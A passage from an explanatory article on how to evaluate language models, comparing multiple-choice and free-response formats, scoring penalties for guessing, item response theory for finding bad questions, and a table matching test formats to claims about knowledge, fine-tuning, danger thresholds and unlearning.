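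Changing the scoring can discourage guessing. With four options, the usual penalty of a third of a point for each wrong answer only makes a blind guess worth the same, on average, as a blank. A larger penalty makes a blank the better choice when a model has no basis for picking an answer. Under other rules, the model assigns a probability to each option or eliminates options until it is unsure. These rules reward a model for judging its own uncertainty well, which is useful but different from the ability to answer correctly.

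Balepur and colleagues also recommend IRT for finding bad questions. If only the weakest of 20 models answers a question correctly, the answer key may be wrong, but if only the strongest does, the question may simply be hard. Both questions have the same success rate, but IRT can tell them apart. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this idea to 20,986 multiple-choice items and 114 models. IRT can also shorten a test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues recovered scores and rankings on safety benchmarks from a small fraction of the questions. With fewer questions to run, evaluators could test a second format, although the most informative questions may differ between formats.

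With all of these repairs, the model still chooses an answer rather than producing one. Balepur and colleagues suggest instead asking for a short written answer, or asking the model to choose an option and justify it. The justification can expose a lucky guess, but someone has to grade it.

Multiple choice still has some advantages over free response. Letter scoring takes little computation and is exact, so two laboratories using the same model and prompt should get almost the same score. Answer-text scoring suits weak models. For some jobs, such as judging which of two responses is better, choosing is also the skill to be measured. Free-response scores include the judge's errors, and converting a benchmark to free response can remove many questions. Raman and colleagues' text filters removed 41% of MMLU-Pro, and the questions lost in such conversions are not a random sample.

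A sensible compromise is to run multiple choice on every question and free response on a random subset of those that can be converted. Evaluators can estimate the interaction from this subset, using the formula for n to choose its size. If the interaction is small, they can use the multiple-choice scores to compare models, but not to determine whether a model would pass a threshold in free response.

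### Matching the formats to the claim

A claim about a single format needs only that format. A developer choosing a model to sort documents into listed categories can simply test it on that. Claims about knowledge or danger need more:

| Purpose | Least set of formats | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models by knowledge | Options shown in several orders, plus free response on a random subset | The models keep their order in both formats, by more than the margin of error |
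| Comparing fine-tuning methods | Options shown, plus answer-text scoring or free response, before and after tuning | One method gains more in both formats after equal practice |
| Testing a danger threshold | The format that human experts took to set the threshold, plus an easier one if a low score is to clear the model | To clear a model, a score below what a dangerous model would almost certainly reach |
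| Checking that knowledge is gone | Letter scoring, answer-text scoring and free response, on hazardous questions and harmless ones from the same field | Hazardous scores match those of a model that never learned the material in every format, and harmless scores hold up |
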